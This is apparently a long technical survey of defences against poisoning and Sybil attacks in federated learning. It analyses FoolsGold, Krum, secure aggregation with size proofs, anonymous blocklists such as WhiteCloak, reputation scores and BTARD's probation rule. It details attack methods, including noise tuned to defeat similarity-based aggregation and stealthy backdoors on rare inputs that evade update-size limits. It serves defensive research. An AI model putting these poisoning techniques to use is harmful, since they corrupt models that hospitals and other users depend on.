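Nothing in the table did better than FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. Label-flipping Sybils start from the same model and train on the same flipped labels, so their updates point in similar directions. FoolsGold never gave them more than 4% of the total weight.

An adversary can remove that resemblance by adding noise. In another of the attacks, every Sybil $s$ sent

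$$v + \sigma\,\varepsilon_s$$

where $v$ is a random vector that all the Sybils share, $\varepsilon_s$ is random noise of about the same length that differs for each Sybil, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Since the noise vectors are almost at right angles to $v$ and to each other, the cosine similarity between two Sybils is about

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

The similarity between Sybils is 1 with no noise, 0.92 at $\sigma = 0.3$ and 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$. The honest hospitals were more alike than the Sybils at $\sigma = 1$ because they were all learning the same medical patterns, so FoolsGold misclassified them as Sybils. With only five Sybils at that noise level, the Sybils' share of the weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, and AUC ended at 0.464.

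The noise that defeats FoolsGold helps other rules. Against ten Sybils at $\sigma = 1$, Krum scored 0.897, because the noisy updates lay far from each other and none looked central. At $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, Krum and FoolsGold both held at about 0.89, while the median produced a model no better than guessing. Tertulino and colleagues conclude that an adversary who knows which rule the server uses can choose a noise level to beat it. An adversary who doesn't know the rule has to guess the level, though one who returns after exclusion could try several.

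### Credentialed hospitals that poison

The gate has no effect on an attacker with a valid credential. Tertulino and colleagues tested this by having the one or two largest of the ten hospitals invert their own labels from round 10, with no Sybils present. The table gives the final AUC in each of three runs for the gate with plain averaging. For the gate with the median, it gives only the mean final AUC.

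| Poisoning hospitals | Gate with plain averaging, each run | Gate with median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Largest one | 0.886, 0.874, 0.480 | 0.894 |
| Largest two | 0.810, 0.219, 0.204 | 0.893 |

These attackers could do so much damage because plain averaging gives large hospitals more weight. The median counts every hospital equally, and two bad hospitals out of ten are well short of half. The researchers therefore recommend the gate followed by a robust rule by default, and plain averaging only where the consortium trusts every member.

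That advice is sensible, but the test behind it was easy for the median. The poisoning hospitals were few, made no attempt to hide and reported their sizes honestly. The researchers did not try backdoors or the stealthy "A Little Is Enough" attack, which ruined a model protected by Krum in tests by Allen-Zhu and colleagues when three of the ten workers were malicious.

Reliable credentials make it easier to catch such a hospital, because an issuer that gives each hospital only one credential provides the stable identities that SafeguardSGD and similar defences need. Those defences can also flag an honest hospital with unusual patients, so a consortium would do better to investigate a suspicious running total than to ban the hospital automatically, and one with ten members is small enough to do so.

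### One organisation with several credentials

The median is fair to small hospitals, but it makes a party's influence depend on how many credentials it holds. Suppose a hospital group runs ten separately licensed clinics and obtains a credential for each, in a consortium with ten honest hospitals. All twenty would pass the gate. If the group's clinics inverted their labels, the median would receive much the same updates as in the test with ten label-flipping Sybils, where it scored 0.186. The attack would require no forgery, and an issuer that checked only licences would have followed its own rules.

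The consortium has to decide what counts as one member. It could issue one credential per ultimate owner, or let each clinic take part but merge the updates from clinics with the same ultimate owner into one update before taking the median. Both options require the issuer to investigate ownership.

A banned hospital can also return as a new legal entity. The time this takes matters more than the paperwork. In the simple model from earlier, an adversary that attacks for $D$ rounds and then waits $W$ rounds to return is active for a share $D/(D+W)$ of the run. If the consortium trains once a day, detection takes five rounds and a new licence takes 180 days, the share is 5/185, or under 3%. If the hospital group already owns a spare licensed company and approval takes five days, the share rises to one half.

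TBFL's registry would not detect that two addresses belong to the same hospital, because it stores revocations by blockchain address and the credential contains no licence number or other name for the hospital. A revoked hospital could generate a new key pair, and the registry would admit it as soon as the issuer signed a credential for the new address. Even an honest hospital could have two identities if it lost its key and the issuer authorised a new address without revoking the old one. Adding the licence number to the credential, and having the registry revoke by licence as well as by address, would close this gap for hospitals that keep the same licence.

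A careless or corrupt issuer can also approve hospitals that do not exist. Tertulino and colleagues accept that the blockchain cannot prevent this, but argue that it leaves a public record of every authorisation. Members could count the entries and question why a consortium of ten had fourteen authorised addresses, but they would need the issuer's files linking addresses to hospitals to identify the four false ones. A consortium could reduce the danger by requiring two members to countersign every approval, so that one bribed official or stolen key would not be enough.

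### Whether a blockchain adds anything

Recording a commitment on a local test node took about 50 milliseconds, or 1% of the five seconds each hospital spent training per round. Public networks were slower, with median confirmation times of 1.2 seconds on a test version of Arbitrum, a "rollup" that processes transactions separately and posts compressed data to Ethereum, and 10.6 seconds on a test version of Ethereum itself. The registry stores only a hash, so the time and cost don't grow with the size of the model, and the delay would be a smaller share of the total for a model that takes hours to train.

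Prices differed far more between the two blockchains. Assuming ether at \$3,000 and a typical fee, Tertulino and colleagues estimate that a round with ten hospitals would cost about \$28 on Ethereum and 14 cents on Arbitrum. Over 100 rounds, that comes to roughly \$2,800 or \$14. Rejected attempts cost the adversary nothing, so fees do not deter it.

The same issuer could sign ordinary certificates and have the server admit only clients that hold one. Tertulino and colleagues say this would exclude Sybils just as well, with negligible overhead. But the operator would then decide whom to admit and keep the only log. The blockchain registry lets every member check the result by showing them each authorisation, revocation and commitment, and it lets several servers share one list.

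The blockchain helps make exclusion last mainly by protecting against an operator who quietly readmits a banned member. In FLARE, the operator can do this with one command on the server, and the other hospitals might never know. On the blockchain, all of them could see a new authorisation for the old address. But if the operator and the issuer colluded to readmit the member under a new address, the member would look like any other newcomer.

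The benefit is also limited because TBFL assumes that the server aggregates exactly the updates the registry admitted. Hospitals that distrust the operator can verify which updates it was supposed to use, but not whether it used them. That would require verifiable aggregation or a trusted execution environment, and TBFL includes neither. A consortium that trusts one operator with the averaging can reasonably also trust it with a certificate list. If members want to audit admissions, the operator could send them all a signed log of approvals, removals and update hashes after each round. This would provide much of the same evidence without a blockchain.

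## Banning clients who stay anonymous

A consortium with an approvals list knows its members by name, but some operators want a server that never learns who its clients are or what any one of them sent. Anonymous credentials hide a client's identity by letting it prove that it has been admitted while using a new pseudonym each round. With secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the clients' updates.

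Secure aggregation makes exclusion harder because the server may be unable to tell which client sent a bad update. If credentials also change every round, the server cannot recognise that client next time, so an ordinary ban list never matches anyone.

### Masks that cancel

The usual form of secure aggregation hides each update with random numbers that cancel when the updates are added up. Suppose three clients hold updates of 2, 3 and 5, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number: 40 for clients 1 and 2, 25 for clients 1 and 3, and 61 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered client subtracts the secret number from its update, and the other adds it to its own.

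| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −40 − 25 | 37 |
| 2 | 3 | +40 − 61 | 82 |
| 3 | 5 | +25 + 61 | 91 |

The numbers sent add up to 210, which wraps round to 10, the sum of the three updates. Individually they look random.

If client 3 loses its connection before sending anything, nothing cancels its masks. Clients therefore give one another shares of their secrets in advance, so that the others can rebuild what is missing. But client 3's message might only be late, and a server that had rebuilt its masks could then read its update. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask. In the protocol that Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, build on, client $i$ sends

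$$y_i = x_i + s_i + \sum_{j<i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j>i} s_{ij} \pmod q$$

where $x_i$ is its update, $s_i$ its private mask and $s_{ij}$ the mask it shares with client $j$. The other clients help the server remove the private mask of a client that finished, or the shared masks of one that dropped out, but never both for the same client.

Suppose client 3 sends an update of 50 instead of 5. The server receives 37, 82 and 36, which give a total of 55. It may notice that the total is unusual, but it cannot tell from the three numbers that client 3 is responsible. It also cannot take a median or run Krum, because both need the individual updates.

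### Checking the size of a hidden update

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, use such proofs to enforce a size limit on updates that the server cannot see. For each parameter $w$, the client sends a commitment

$$g^{w} h^{r}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are fixed public values and $r$ is the client's mask. The commitment hides $w$ but prevents the client from changing it later. When the server multiplies the clients' commitments together, the exponents add up, the masks cancel as before, and the server can work out the sum.

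The client attaches a proof that each committed parameter lies within a range, or that the squares of all the parameters add up to less than a limit. The second kind of proof also needs a range check, because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped at 100, for example, a parameter of 10 would have a square of 0, and a large update could pass as a tiny one. If a proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.

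With RoFL's proofs, each client uploaded 51 MB for a model with 262,000 parameters and the simpler range limit, 48 times as much as without protection. ACORN commits to the whole update at once and adds at most 5% to the traffic of secure aggregation. One version, ACORN-detect, can establish that someone cheated but not who, and it abandons the round. The other, ACORN-robust, identifies the cheating client and removes its update. It makes each pair of neighbours commit to the mask they share, so a mismatch exposes a client that used the wrong one.

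With ACORN-robust, as with Muñoz-González and colleagues' filter, a ban mainly saves work, because even without one the server would reject client 3's update of 50 every time. A ban matters more under ACORN-detect, because one client that kept returning with invalid updates could force the server to abandon every round.

### What a size limit misses

Lycklama and colleagues tested the limit on update size against backdoors in a digit classifier with 30 clients per round and a photograph classifier with 40. Without a limit, one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. A limit of 1.5 times the median update size stopped this.

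In the next experiment, one malicious client took part in every round. The success rate stayed below 10% for backdoors on common inputs, such as labelling green cars as birds, but slowly rose for backdoors on rare inputs. The digit classifier labelled half of the targeted European-style 7s as 1s after 75 rounds, and the photograph classifier labelled half of the targeted Southwest Airlines planes as trucks after 500. Few honest clients have such examples, so their updates do little to correct the error.

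This attacker stays within the limit and never fails a proof, so a ban list based on failed proofs will never include it. It must take part in many rounds, though. Lycklama and colleagues think this is unlikely among phones, because the attacker would have to control more than 1% of them, but a hospital in a small consortium already takes part in every round.

A server could use a trained classifier to look for subtler signs of malicious updates. *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates* (2026) runs one on updates while they are still encrypted. The classifier identifies malicious updates with 90% to 94% accuracy, and a whole aggregation takes 9 to 26 seconds. Banning the clients it flags could exclude more attackers, but also more honest clients.

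### Blocking a secret that nobody sees

A ban on an anonymous client must apply to every pseudonym the client uses. BLAC, which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2007 for anonymous users of websites, enforces such a ban without a trusted party who can unmask people. The server publishes offenders' pseudonyms, and anyone who wants to enter must prove that none of them is theirs.

Each client has a long-term secret $k$. To make a pseudonym it picks a random number $\xi$ and computes

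$$t = F_k(\xi)$$

where $F$ is a pseudorandom function, meaning that its output looks random to anyone who does not know $k$. The client shows the server $\xi$ and $t$. If it misbehaves, the server adds the pair to the blocklist. To enter again, a client with a new pair $(\xi, t)$ has to prove in zero knowledge that it knows a $k$ for which three things hold:

- an issuer has signed a commitment to $k$;
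- $t = F_k(\xi)$;
- $F_k(\xi_m) \neq t_m$ for every pair $(\xi_m, t_m)$ on the blocklist.

A toy version of $F$ multiplies $k$ by $\xi$ and keeps the remainder after division by 101. It is not secure, since anyone could divide to recover $k$. Suppose Alice's secret is 7 and Bob's is 12. Bob picks 30 and gets 57, the remainder when 12 × 30 = 360 is divided by 101. He sends a bad update, and the server lists the pair (30, 57). In the next round Bob picks 45 and appears as (45, 35), which looks unrelated to the listed pair. But he now has to prove that his secret does not turn 30 into 57, and he can't, because it does. Alice's secret turns 30 into 8, so she passes. The server learns only that her secret did not produce the listed pair.

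In BLAC, the server's work to check one proof grows in proportion to the length of the blocklist (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021, *SNARKBlock*). SNARKBlock reduces that work by combining many short proofs into one, which also shows that they all use the same hidden secret.

### WhiteCloak, round by round

Lu, Cui and Lu, in *WhiteCloak*, brought this method to federated learning at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They start from ACORN, which lets a server ban clients only if it knows who they are. With a fresh anonymous credential every round, a client that ACORN had caught could simply rejoin. WhiteCloak works as follows:

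1. A client registers with an issuer under a unique ID, which serves as its secret $k$. The issuer signs a commitment to the ID.
2. In each round the client picks a new $\xi$ and computes a new credential $F_k(\xi)$.
3. It proves that its ID is registered, that the credential comes from that ID, and that the ID did not produce any credential on the blocklist.
4. It links the three proofs by showing that they share one hidden ID. Otherwise a banned client could prove its own registration and use a friend's ID for the blocklist check.
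5. The server checks the proofs, admits the client and runs secure aggregation with a size limit.
6. If an update breaks the limit, the server lists the client's credential. The other clients help it rebuild the masks, and it takes the update out of the sum.

(The formula for the blocklist check in the paper's main text compares the wrong pair of values, but its worked example with two clients matches the version above.)

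The blocklist has several levels, and only clients on the highest one are banned. A first offence puts a credential on level 1, a second on level 2, and so on up to level $q$, which the operator chooses. Lu and colleagues also describe bans that expire after a fixed time, and an appeal in which the client resubmits its original proof for the server to recheck.

### The published costs

Lu and colleagues compare WhiteCloak with ACORN for 500 clients and 25 blocklist entries. On the MNIST digits, WhiteCloak needs 8.01 seconds and 5.70 KB, while ACORN needs 6.59 seconds and 5.67 KB. WhiteCloak spends 0.76 of the extra 1.42 seconds on the blocklist and 0.66 on removing bad updates. On a much larger text model trained on Shakespeare, WhiteCloak adds 1.77 seconds to a round of about 520 seconds.

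The traffic figures need correcting. Another table in the same paper gives them in megabytes, the correct unit, and puts the extra traffic at 35.68 KB per client per round, so the introduction's figure of 0.03 KB per client should be about 0.03 MB. WhiteCloak's total also makes the increase look negligible, because it adds a single round of blocklist traffic to Bell and colleagues' 5.67 MB, which is one client's traffic over all 160 rounds of training. The table gives both amounts per round.

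| Task | Rounds | ACORN, whole run | ACORN, per round | Increase from WhiteCloak's 35.68 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 160 | 5.67 MB | 35 KB | 101% |
| CIFAR-10, small model | 100 | 11.19 MB | 112 KB | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, large model | 160 | 77.96 MB | 487 KB | 7% |
| Shakespeare | 20 | 29.12 MB | 1,456 KB | 2.5% |

WhiteCloak therefore doubles the traffic for the smallest model and increases it by 2.5% for Shakespeare, rather than the 0.1% given in the abstract. Still, 36 KB is a small amount for a phone to send.

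Lu and colleagues' ACORN figures also understate the baseline. They are labeled ACORN-robust, the version that can identify and remove a cheat, but they match Bell and colleagues' measurements of ACORN-detect, which cannot. For 100 clients and 10,000 parameters, Bell and colleagues put a client's traffic at 47 KB with ACORN-detect and 365 KB with ACORN-robust. An operator who wants to ban individuals should plan for 365 KB per client, plus whatever WhiteCloak adds.

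### Long blocklists

Twenty-five entries is a short list. WhiteCloak groups entries by the round in which they were added, and a client can reuse its proofs for old groups, so it has to make a new proof only for the newest one. Making that proof takes longer when the group has more entries, and combining and checking all the proofs takes longer when there are more groups. The 35.68 KB does not include the list itself, which clients also have to download.

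Reuse suits a hospital that takes part in every round but does little for a phone that takes part once. If a service added 25 clients to its ban list in each of 400 rounds, a phone joining in round 401 would have to prove that none of the 10,000 entries, in 400 groups, was its own. Because the list is public, the phone could do some of this work in advance, while charging.

Removing an entry from a SNARKBlock list also creates work, because the remaining users have to redo their proofs (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *ShadowBlock*). WhiteCloak uses the same proof system, so its users probably have to do the same when a ban expires or an appeal succeeds. An operator could make this less frequent by deleting expired entries in batches, but some clients would then stay banned longer than intended.

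### Strikes and mistakes

Allowing several offences before a ban protects honest clients if the server's mistakes are rare. Suppose the server wrongly flags an honest client in one round out of 1,000, independently each time. Over 100 rounds, a one-strike rule would ban 9.5% of honest clients, and a three-strike rule only about 0.015%. But if the server wrongly flags 5% of honest updates, as a filter on encrypted updates might, a three-strike rule would ban 88% of honest clients, and a ten-strike rule would still ban about 3%. Extra strikes help least when a detector keeps flagging the same clients for their unusual data.

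In a WhiteCloak appeal, the server checks the original proof again, which can correct a faulty verification. A client that a statistical filter flagged for its unusual data would get the same result the second time, so an appeal would not help it.

Because credentials change every round, the server cannot tell whether a flagged client has offended before. It has to ask the client to prove that it is not already on level 1, level 2 and so on, and a client with an earlier offence can disconnect instead of answering. If the server treats silence as a first offence, the adversary never reaches the level that bans it, but treating silence as a final offence bans honest clients that lost their connection.

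A variant of BLAC avoids this problem by counting offences at the door. All offences go on one list, and every client proves on entry that fewer than $d$ of the listed pseudonyms came from its secret:

$$\#\{m : F_k(\xi_m) = t_m\} < d$$

The ban then works without the offender's cooperation after the attack, because the offender cannot enter the next round without the proof. The drawback is a longer list, because first offences count towards everyone's proof.

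### A server that bans honest clients

Anonymity gives honest clients some protection against a hostile operator, who cannot target a particular hospital without knowing which credential belongs to it. Other clients cannot frame the hospital either, because they would need its secret to make a credential in its name. But the server can blocklist any credential it has seen, whether or not the update sent with it was bad.

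WhiteCloak's security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that if the server is dishonest, the protocol can flag a client but cannot safely remove its update. They propose that the issuer, the server and the clients keep a shared record of every proof and verdict, so that a client could show that the server had rejected a valid proof. They leave the full design to future work.

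*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) reverses the roles and has the server prove to the clients that it ran its detection procedure correctly. This would expose an operator who fabricated verdicts, but it would not help a client that the procedure itself misjudges.

### One registration, many credentials

WhiteCloak stops a banned client from returning under a new credential, as long as the client cannot register again. Lu and colleagues require each client to have a "unique immutable real identity", which the issuer verifies. A client that registered again under another ID would pass every proof, because the new ID would have produced none of the listed credentials. The issuer, rather than the training server, therefore has to prevent re-entry.

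Unique registration also does not by itself prevent Sybil attacks within a round. The client chooses $\xi$ itself, so it can make a hundred credentials from one ID and use them all at once. Each would pass the three checks, and because the credentials are anonymous, the server cannot tell that they come from the same client. In Lycklama and colleagues' digit experiment, an attacker who controlled 8 of the 30 clients in each round made a backdoor on common inputs succeed more than half the time, despite the size limit.

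A simple fix is to require every client to use the round number as $\xi$. A second credential from the same ID in the same round is then identical to the first, so the server can reject it. In the toy example, Bob's credential for round 45 is always 35. SyRA, a signature scheme that *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites, provides this property by allowing each person one pseudonym per context.

The same trick can limit how often a client takes part, without any blocklist. If $\xi$ is the name of the training task, each registered client gets one credential for the whole task. If $\xi$ combines the week with a counter from 1 to 3, each client gets three credentials a week. Phones rarely take part twice in a task, so limiting each phone to one credential would achieve most of what a ban does, even against attackers that the server never detects. Hospitals need to take part repeatedly, so a consortium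 still needs a way to ban them.

### Registering again after a ban

Lost credentials are harder to deal with when clients are anonymous. The issuer cannot compare a new application with its files on banned clients, because nobody knows who those clients are. If a banned client says it has lost its phone and asks for a new credential, the issuer cannot check whether the old one is on the blocklist, and issuing a replacement cancels the ban. Refusing all replacements would shut out honest clients who have lost their phones.

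One solution is to derive the secret from something that survives the loss. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (2019) generates a single anonymous identifier from each identity card or electronic passport. Someone who bought a new phone but kept the same card would get the same identifier, and any ban would still apply. Government wallets may make such checks more practical. *Clear Human Web* cites a January 2026 specification for zero-knowledge proofs in the European Union's digital identity wallet. Where no such document exists, as with most devices, the issuer could at least delay replacements, so a banned client would have to wait to return.

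An issuer may also discover that it registered someone by mistake, such as a hospital that does not exist. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) describes a way for a participant to prove that its one-time identifier belongs to a registration that is on an allow list and not on a block list, without revealing which one. The issuer can then cancel the false hospital's registration directly. A training server could not use this block list alone to ban the sender of a bad update, because it cannot link an identifier to a registration. A complete system would need both a list of cancelled registrations and a list of offending credentials.

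WhiteCloak uses client IDs as secrets, so the issuer's records of those IDs put anonymity at risk. Anyone with a copy could compute $F_k(\xi)$ for every registered ID and see which one matches a credential. For a million clients, this takes a million quick calculations. A client could instead choose a long random secret and have the issuer sign a commitment to it without seeing the secret. The issuer would record only that this client has received its one signature.

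On phones, the issuer would need both device attestation and a mark that survives reinstallation. Otherwise a blocklisted client could get a new secret by reinstalling the app.

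## Entry costs and probation where anyone may join

Device attestation, consortium files and anonymous credentials all depend on someone who can tell one applicant from another. Some training runs have nobody in that role and accept updates from anyone with suitable hardware and an internet connection, so an excluded client can return with a new key pair. The operator cannot refuse a returning client it does not recognise, but it can require every newcomer to spend money, computing power or time before its updates count.

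### Why honest newcomers pay for other people's records

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled online communities in which people can change their names for free. Players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name, but nobody can tell a new player from an old one with a new name.

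With permanent names, players can sustain cooperation by defecting for one period against anyone who has just cheated. The rule fails when new names are free, because a cheater can collect the payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer, whom everyone treats well.

Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates, but a veteran who meets one defects with probability $q$, which has to be just high enough to make cheating unprofitable. Cheating gains a veteran 1. If it is still in the game next period, which has probability $1-\alpha$, it must play as a newcomer. It then meets a veteran with probability $1-\alpha$ and, with probability $q$, loses 1 where it would have earned 1. It also gives up its own chance to exploit a newcomer. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the gain and the loss balance when

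$$(1-\alpha)\,q\,\bigl[2(1-\alpha)+\alpha\bigr] = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

If a tenth of the players leave each period ($\alpha = 0.1$), veterans must exploit newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer's expected payoff in its first period is about −0.05, compared with 1.06 for a veteran. The average payoff over all players falls from 1 to $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, or 0.947.

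A gentler rule, punishing newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated, fails in a large population because someone defects in almost every period, through malice or by accident. Friedman and Resnick prove that under these conditions no equilibrium produces significantly more cooperation than paying dues. Distrust of newcomers therefore results from free names, and a better-designed reputation system cannot remove it.

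The proof applies to players who want to do well in the game. Someone who poisons a model to harm its owner may not care about dues, and the game-theoretic model treats such players as a small malicious minority that nothing deters. Dues only limit how often these players can attack.

### Starting scores

A misbehaving client benefits from re-registering if the influence it would gain as a newcomer outweighs the burden of obtaining a new identity. Where identities are free and influence rises with a reputation score, an operator can check for this incentive by comparing the score newcomers start with to the score of a client caught misbehaving. If newcomers start higher, the client benefits from re-registering.

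OpenCLAW-Nexus fails this test. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, describe a federated learning system without a central server, in which each node has a reputation between 0 and 1. After each round, at least three evaluators test whether a node's update improves accuracy on a public set of examples, and the majority decides whether it passes. The system keeps a count of passes $a$ and failures $b$, both starting at 1. Each round it multiplies both by 0.95 and adds 1 to one of them. The reputation is

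$$r = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

and an update's weight is proportional to $r$ times the number of training examples.

A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, which drops to 0.33 if its first update fails. Re-registering restores it to 0.5, so its next update counts for about 50% more than it would have under its old identity. In a deployment with 1,000 nodes, honest nodes rose above 0.85 after about 50 rounds and unreliable ones fell below 0.40, so an unreliable node could have gained at least 25% more weight by re-registering.

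The gain from taking a new name depends on how often a node misbehaves. The unreliable nodes had a 40% chance of submitting incorrect gradients. If their other updates had all passed, the formula would have given them scores near 0.6, and a new name would have lowered those scores. Judging by their reported scores, they failed more often than that. An attacker with an established reputation of 0.85 also has reason to use it up before taking a new name, since it can fail ten evaluations in a row before its score drops below a newcomer's.

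Jia and colleagues bar new identities, for their first 100 cycles, from coordinating aggregation and from votes that need a large majority. But newcomers can still submit training updates during this cooldown, which is all a poisoner needs. Selection for training favours proven nodes only slightly, because reputation makes up 30% of the selection score and hardware, current load and network delay make up the rest. Other things being equal, an idle newcomer outranks a node with a reputation of 0.85 whose load is above about 50%.

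Their Sybil experiment tested votes on whether to accept a new model. They added up to 300 Sybil identities, each with a reputation of 0.5, to 1,000 honest nodes, and measured how often the network's verdict matched the correct one. With 300 Sybils, the results were:

| How the network weighs votes | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| By reputation | 84.2% |
| Equally, after each identity solves a puzzle | 62.8% |
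| By a fixed initial stake | 47.6% |

Reputation did best, but the puzzle took only five seconds of processor time, so one processor could have created all 300 identities in 25 minutes. A harder puzzle might have done much better. Jia and colleagues do not give the size of the stake, and they report single runs.

A lower starting score would have helped further. If honest nodes have a reputation of 0.85, 300 Sybils starting at 0.5 hold 15% of the voting weight, compared with 23% when every identity has one vote. Starting them at 0.1 would cut their share to 3.4%. In a separate test, Jia and colleagues found a starting score of 0.5 close to optimal, but they measured how many rounds succeeded with unreliable nodes present and did not test what happened when those nodes returned under new identities.

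### Recomputing other people's work

A reputation based on accuracy can miss an update that improves the model and also plants a backdoor. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, use a stricter check, in which participants recompute one another's gradients. In their protocol, BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), a group of peers trains a model without a server, on data that all of them can see. Each step works as follows:

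1. Every peer computes a gradient on a batch of examples chosen by a public random seed, and publishes a hash of the result.
2. The peers divide the gradients into parts, and each peer combines one part from everybody. They use CenteredClip, a robust rule that limits how far any single contribution can pull the result.
3. The peers generate a random number together. Each commits to a secret value before anyone reveals theirs, so nobody can choose the outcome.
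4. The random number selects $m$ validators and $m$ peers for them to check. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of contributing one of its own.
5. If the hashes differ, the validator accuses its target. All the peers then recompute the gradient and ban the target if it cheated, or the validator if the accusation was false.

Malicious validators can approve each other's false gradients, but they cannot arrange to check each other. With $n$ peers, of which a fraction $\delta$ are malicious, the chance that an honest validator checks a particular attacker in a given step is about

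$$p = \frac{m(1-\delta)}{n}$$

With 16 peers, seven of them malicious, and one validator, the chance that a bad gradient gets its sender banned is $(9/16)/16 = 9/256$, or 3.5%. An attacker therefore submits about 28 bad gradients on average before being banned, and seven attackers together submit about 200. Attacking less often does not raise this average, because each bad gradient carries the same risk.

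The figure of 200 assumes that the group never changes. If banned peers stay out, each ban leaves fewer peers to check and a larger share of them honest, so the total falls to about 135. If a new malicious identity immediately replaces each banned one, the group stays the same and each new identity adds another 28 bad gradients. Seven attackers with ten identities each could send about 2,000.

Gorbunov and colleagues start from the formula above but then state a more favourable bound, that $p$ is at least $m/n$. In the example, $m/n$ is 1/16, which is larger than 9/256 and would imply 16 bad gradients per attacker, or 112 in all. The inequality holds only after the peers have banned four of the seven attackers and the group has shrunk to 12. The error matters little for the theorems, which ignore constant factors and assume that at most about a tenth of the peers are malicious. But an operator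 who used $m/n$ to set a fee or deposit when nearly half the peers were malicious would underestimate the number of attacks by almost half.

Re-entry does more damage because these theorems, like the proofs about running totals, assume fixed membership, and an attacker who can always return can cheat any number of times.

Re-entry weakens another of BTARD's safeguards. Some misbehaviour is visible to only one peer, for example when an attacker withholds data from it. The victim may remove the offender without proof, but must leave the run too. With fixed identities, a malicious minority cannot use this rule to increase its share of the group. If seven of 16 peers are malicious, removing one attacker and one honest peer leaves six of 14, a slightly smaller share. But if attackers can return and the honest peers they remove do not, three such exchanges leave seven malicious peers and six honest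 ones.

### How BTARD performed when bans held

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with seven malicious peers out of 16. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the other peers had banned them all, usually within 150 steps. With two validators and strong clipping, accuracy soon recovered from every attack tested, including "A Little Is Enough". Validation used an eighth of the group's computing power.

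When the attackers attacked only every tenth step, they lasted about ten times as long but did less damage at the peak. In a larger test on a language model, with 31 malicious machines out of 64 and four validators, the honest machines banned all the attackers in 100 to 150 steps. The model caught up with its normal progress after about 150 steps, although the test ran each of two attacks only once.

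These experiments support the protocol even with far more attackers than the theorems cover. But the list of peers could only shrink, so the experiments did not test what happens when a banned peer returns.

### Probation that costs computing power

Gorbunov and colleagues add a probation rule for runs that newcomers can join midway. A newcomer computes gradients and publishes their hashes like the other peers, but they leave its gradients out of the model. It becomes trusted after validators have approved $T$ of its gradients. It must still publish a correct hash for every step, and a single missing or false hash leads to a ban.

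The rule ties influence to computing power. Suppose an attacker has one graphics processor and splits its time between two identities, computing an honest gradient for one with probability $x$ and for the other with probability $1-x$. The expected number of identities that pass probation is

$$x^T + (1-x)^T$$

With $T=10$ and an even split, this is about 0.002. An attacker that devotes the whole processor to one identity is certain to get it trusted. The attacker's influence is therefore limited by how many processors it has, even if it creates a thousand identities.

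An adversary also needs a separate machine for each spare identity it keeps waiting in parallel, which it would not need under a plain waiting period. The rule comes close to the simultaneous testing that Douceur's argument requires, because every trusted peer has to work in every step.

Gorbunov and colleagues estimate that a newcomer needs $T/p$ steps to pass, counting only checks by honest validators. An attacker with one machine would then work honestly for $T/p$ steps, attack for an average of $1/p$ steps and start again. In terms of the earlier model, $D = 1/p$ and $W = T/p$, so the share of steps it attacks is

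$$\frac{1}{1+T}$$

With $T=10$, that is 9%. However, the rule as written also counts approvals from malicious validators. In the example with 16 peers, this would shorten the wait from about 284 steps to 160 and raise the share to 15%, so an operator should set $T$ with some margin.

Gorbunov and colleagues recommend making probation long enough for the model to recover from an attack before the attackers can return. In their two main setups, when almost half the peers were malicious, a probation lasting 10% of the training time was more than three times as long as the worst recovery. When about 20% of peers were malicious, 1% of the training time was enough. For the image classifier, which trained for 25,000 steps, 10% is 2,500 steps, or about 88 approvals by honest validators if there is one validator per step.

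Gorbunov and colleagues describe the probation rule as a heuristic and prove no guarantee for it. The recovery times also come from runs in which attackers struck once and never returned, so they do not show how well a model recovers from repeated attacks. Gorbunov and colleagues accept that nobody can ban an attacker completely, since it can always earn a new identity with honest work.

Honest newcomers have to do this work too. The language model took two to three days to train, so with a 10% probation each volunteer would have spent five to seven hours on computing that never reached the model. Someone offering a machine for an evening might never contribute anything. Friedman and Resnick found that dues are more efficient when they pass from newcomers to veterans than when they are wasted. BTARD's probation is the less efficient kind, because it discards the newcomers' work.

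The number of peers on probation cannot exceed half the number of trusted ones, and any further applicants have to queue. This keeps newcomers from overwhelming a small group, but an adversary could fill the probation places with identities that do no real work, and honest applicants would have to wait until validators caught those identities.

### Private data rules out recomputation

BTARD's validators can recompute a peer's gradient only because they have the same data as that peer. A hospital in a federated system cannot give strangers access to its patient records, so they cannot check its gradients this way.

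Trusted execution environments could run the check without exposing the records, but the guarantee would be weaker than BTARD's. BTARD uses a public seed to choose the examples, whereas a federated client supplies its own, which could be false. Attested phones have the same problem.

Gorbunov and colleagues cite a proof by He and colleagues that if honest clients have different data, no method can guarantee an error below an amount proportional to $\delta\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ measures how much their gradients differ. Attackers can hide a bias of about that size among the differences between honest clients. BTARD avoids this limit because all its peers draw from the same data.

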